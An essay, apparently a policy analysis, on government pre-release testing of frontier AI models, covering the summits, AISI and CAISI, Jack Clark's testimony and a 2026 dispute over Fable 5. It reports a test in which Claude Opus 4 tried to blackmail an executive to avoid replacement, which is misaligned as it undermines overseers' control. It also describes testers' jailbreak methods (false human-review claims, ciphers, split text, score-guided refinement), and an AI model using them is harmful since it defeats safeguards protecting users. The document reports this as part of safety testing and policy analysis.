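Campaigners had also called the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity". In an open letter organised by Britain's Trades Union Congress and two other groups, more than a hundred signatories said it gave too much attention to big technology companies and speculative risks, and too little to the workers and communities that AI was already affecting. For people who held this view, Paris was an improvement. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the turn away from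 safety, though he thought the press had made too much of a supposed victory of innovation over regulation. A country with no frontier AI company may also reasonably care more about getting access to the technology than about how others test it.

But the Paris summit did not need to drop one subject to add the other. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, favours future summits with two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on wider public benefits. If that failed, governments might need a separate forum for the risks, perhaps drawing on the history of nuclear diplomacy. According to CSIS, some European officials doubted that there should be more summits at all. India nevertheless hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit.

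No verdict from Clark on the Paris summit has been found either. He did not mention it in *Import AI 399* (2025), published on the summit's opening day, or in *Import AI 400* (2025) a week later. In both issues he wrote about how easily people could now copy advanced AI. University researchers had made s1, a model that could reason through hard problems, using a free Chinese model, 1,000 worked examples and about seven hours of training on one high-end chip. It was not as good as the best reasoning models, but Clark expected tens of thousands of interesting new ones that year. He thought the science of spreading powerful AI cheaply was "coming together before our eyes".

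Clark did not connect this to the summits, but it is a problem for them because a promise from sixteen companies does not bind a laboratory that copies their work. But the makers of s1 took their worked examples from Google's Gemini, and Apple researchers whose work Clark described found that, when one model learns from another's output, the teacher's quality matters more than its size. As long as the copies depend on the best models from large companies, new dangerous abilities will probably appear at those companies first, and their promises will still be useful.

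## Whether testing before release should be voluntary or required

Leading companies agreed at Bletchley Park that governments should help test new models before release. Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without first giving UK AISI access, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had given it access. Anthropic's Claude 3 was then the most powerful language model available to the public. Clark told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." The Center for AI Safety quoted his remark in a newsletter on the dispute.

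The remark was awkward because Clark had made access to every frontier model the top priority in his plan for the same British body. Just that January, Axios reported, he had also asked for ample funding for the American institute. He may have been thinking of the practical difficulties. A company that sells access through an API can open an account for a tester in minutes, but it takes more work to supply a version without safety filters, agree on who sees the results and keep the release date open during testing. Anthropic has outlined a testing regime that starts with practice runs to find out whether the tests work and are feasible. Google DeepMind, however, had already managed to provide access before release.

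It is less clear whether the other companies broke a promise, because nobody had published the terms of the Bletchley agreement. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that a firm commitment had existed, and its editors reworded their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. The companies did not deny the promise when Politico asked. They probably broke the spirit of the agreement, though it was too vague for them to have broken its terms.

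The companies had other objections to voluntary testing. Meta's spokesperson said that Meta was an American company and should only have to follow American rules. People at other laboratories worried that testers might leak trade secrets or slow down releases. These objections would be stronger against compulsory testing.

### What the testers received and found

Two months after Clark's remark, Anthropic let UK AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and UK AISI shared its results with its US counterpart. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move". That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the US institute. Clark welcomed Anthropic's agreement and later told Congress that the company gained government expertise while officials got an early look at new AI. Tech Policy Press considered the agreements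 a significant step towards transparency but was unsure what they would mean in practice. OpenAI had made a similar pledge to Britain in 2023, and a year later it was still unclear whether the company had given UK AISI any models before launch.

The US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint test results in November 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had run "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic had released the model in October, so customers had been using it for weeks before the institutes published their findings.

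The fullest description of the later work is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Much of the work concerned the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system meant to spot and stop jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The testers received models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests the system was supposed to block.

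The testers could even see the classifiers' scores. Suppose the system blocks any request with a danger score above 0.5, and a tester's request scores 0.9. If rewording lowers the score to 0.7, the request is still blocked, but the tester knows that the rewording helped, which an ordinary attacker couldn't tell from two identical refusals.

With this access, the testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and broke forbidden text into harmless-looking pieces. One of their universal jailbreaks, which work across a broad range of requests, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one vulnerability. The testers also built software that made repeated small improvements to a weak attack until it was strong.

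Clark's 2023 guess that API access would be enough for most of the testing work seems fairly accurate here, if a company also supplies unprotected models and inside information. But Anthropic gave the testers all this voluntarily. Anthropic also wrote the account, which describes no case in which the testers advised against a release or delayed one. They seem like very good security consultants, which is useful but falls short of the check on company power that Clark had wanted.

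### What Clark asked Congress for

Testifying to a House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025, Clark described the testing agreement as a voluntary research partnership under which Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems" (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He said this partly to reassure the committee about delays to releases. Anthropic had released some of the world's most capable models while taking part in the tests, so testing had evidently not stopped it from competing.

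Clark asked Congress to fund more testing at CAISI, as the American body was by then called, for both national security risks and stranger ones. In one experiment, Anthropic had put its Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional company, with access to emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested.

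His main evidence, though, concerned a Chinese model, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused to answer four. Two Claude 4 models refused twelve and thirteen. Public tests had suggested that the new R1 was close to the best American models, but on Anthropic's private tests it was about six months behind. Clark concluded that governments needed their own tests and should keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. He had a good point, and his own evidence supported it, because it came from a company testing a competitor's model.

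In his testimony, Clark also cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", which indicated that some risks are difficult to test for, and said this underscored "a need for trust in AI model developers". That claim fits poorly with the rest of his case. One could as easily conclude that if tests miss some dangers, a government has more need of other checks and less reason to take a developer's word.

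In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers from that September, Clark (2025) asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. Senators had already introduced a bill in April 2024 to give its predecessor a formal legal basis. Clark also wanted CAISI to have staff who understood both AI and national security, and better access to classified computers. He wrote that Anthropic could test for some dangers itself but knew less about national security than the government did.

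Representative Haley Stevens asked how Congress could "require or incentivize" safety tests of foreign models. Clark recommended export controls and a stronger CAISI that would evaluate all frontier systems before widespread deployment. He didn't say what should happen if a developer refused. Congress could pass a law requiring American companies to submit their models for testing, but a Chinese company can post its model's weights online without U.S. approval.

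In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger thezvi found Clark frustrating at the June hearing. Thezvi wrote that Clark said many helpful things and was right to stress testing, but used it to reassure people when he should have told them how bad the situation was. Clark may also have been mild for commercial reasons. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw companies building cosy relationships with the testing bodies while trying to avoid strict rules. Clark's requests to Congress would have cost Anthropic very little, although within a year the company was asking for rules that could cost it a lot.

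### The proposal for a power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework, its proposals for what governments should do soon about the most serious risks. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed such risks. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations; a fixed fine of a few million dollars would mean little to a company the size of Anthropic.

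The rules would apply only to large models made by large developers. Training the model must have taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A university could therefore train a model of any size without coming under the rules, and so could a start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $900 million.

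These thresholds measure money and computing power instead of danger. That makes them easy to check before anyone has tested the model. But a cheap model that copies an expensive one, as s1 did, could be dangerous and still fall below them.

Dario Amodei, writing in his own name, argued that the authorities should have frontier models tested and audited, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. He compared the models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that if a model fell short, its release should be "blocked or reversed". He thought it was time to go beyond transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

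Clark had left day-to-day policy work that March, and he is not known to have defended the thresholds or penalties himself. In his 2023 essay, he had already imagined a government making release conditional on a test. But when addressing Congress in 2025, he presented the company's freedom to release its models as a feature of the system. Anthropic's framework would end that freedom in the most serious cases.

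In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this was a convenient argument for people who wanted AI to develop faster. The thresholds weaken the accusation somewhat, since they would exempt most small rivals. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that they would cover only a small number of companies, including Anthropic. But a company that has just crossed a threshold would have to pay for audits and security that Anthropic already has, so the rules could still favour the leading companies.

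Companies also worry about delay. Anthropic proposed a two-stage system, much like the one UK AISI had described. It would start with a very fast automated test so that harmless models would not have to wait for slow tests.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The government soon blocked one of Anthropic's own models by other means. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divided testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

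Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict safeguards on 9 June. Its abilities were similar to those of Mythos, a model the company considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from both Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign nationals from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all customers.

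The reported cause was a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

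The Center for AI Safety was less sympathetic. It argued that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the government had grounds to worry if someone could easily get round them. Both sides have a case, and which is stronger depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

Fable 5 had already been through the kind of testing Clark wanted. The American government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The tests informed Anthropic's decision to release the model, but they did not prevent the government from intervening when it judged the risk differently. Anthropic repeated that it wanted government to be able to block unsafe models through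 a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and wrote that the process used in this case met none of those standards.

A voluntary system was not enough for the government either. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that he had resisted. By contrast, OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Kahn (2026) in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*.

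Clark confirmed at a Semafor conference in April that Anthropic had briefed the administration on Mythos even while it was suing the government, according to ainauten's *Anthropic co-founder confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos*. It is unclear whether he joined the talks in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic holds talks with US in bid to lift curbs* (2026) reported that senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Four days later, Trump said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

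The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that it could restore Fable. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which might have helped in the dispute over this jailbreak.

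By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Groups on the left and right asked to see it. A company may not feel very free to refuse a voluntary test if the government can suddenly bar customers from using its models.

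### Which government tests first

Britain lost access next. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

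American officials wanted to secure their own systems before anyone shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason if a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. But one official also gave Politico another reason, "because they're American companies", which is the argument Meta made in 2024 and the White House now makes. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. In June, though, UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks as the American government.

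Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that only some American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad "as quickly as possible". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, as the second model in a month that Anthropic had withheld from the British. Yet Anthropic's *Policy*, on its website, says that the company submits its systems to both governments before deployment and wants independent evaluation to become standard practice.

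The request to hold back models came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross also helped run the American testing centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited him and another White House official, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

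In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that two former government officials said staff of CAISSI, as the centre had become, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why.

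Critics told the AP that politics might shape CAISI's findings, or that officials might soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That comparison understates American spending on testing, because the security agencies now do some of the work, though they publish little.

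An article in Tech Policy Press made a different complaint, that the centre's tests were not independent of the industry. The centre now had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The article called for testing by researchers outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies, who would also look at matters such as privacy. Its example was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But METR also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models.

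In 2025, Clark proposed making the centre permanent and funding it properly. That might have made it harder for the White House to rearrange the staff, but Congress would also have to give the testers the right to see the models and publish what they find. Clark asked for neither right in his testimony or his written answers. Anthropic's framework does include outside evaluation and public results, but Anthropic proposes giving the power to block a release to the federal government, which has stopped publishing its own tests.
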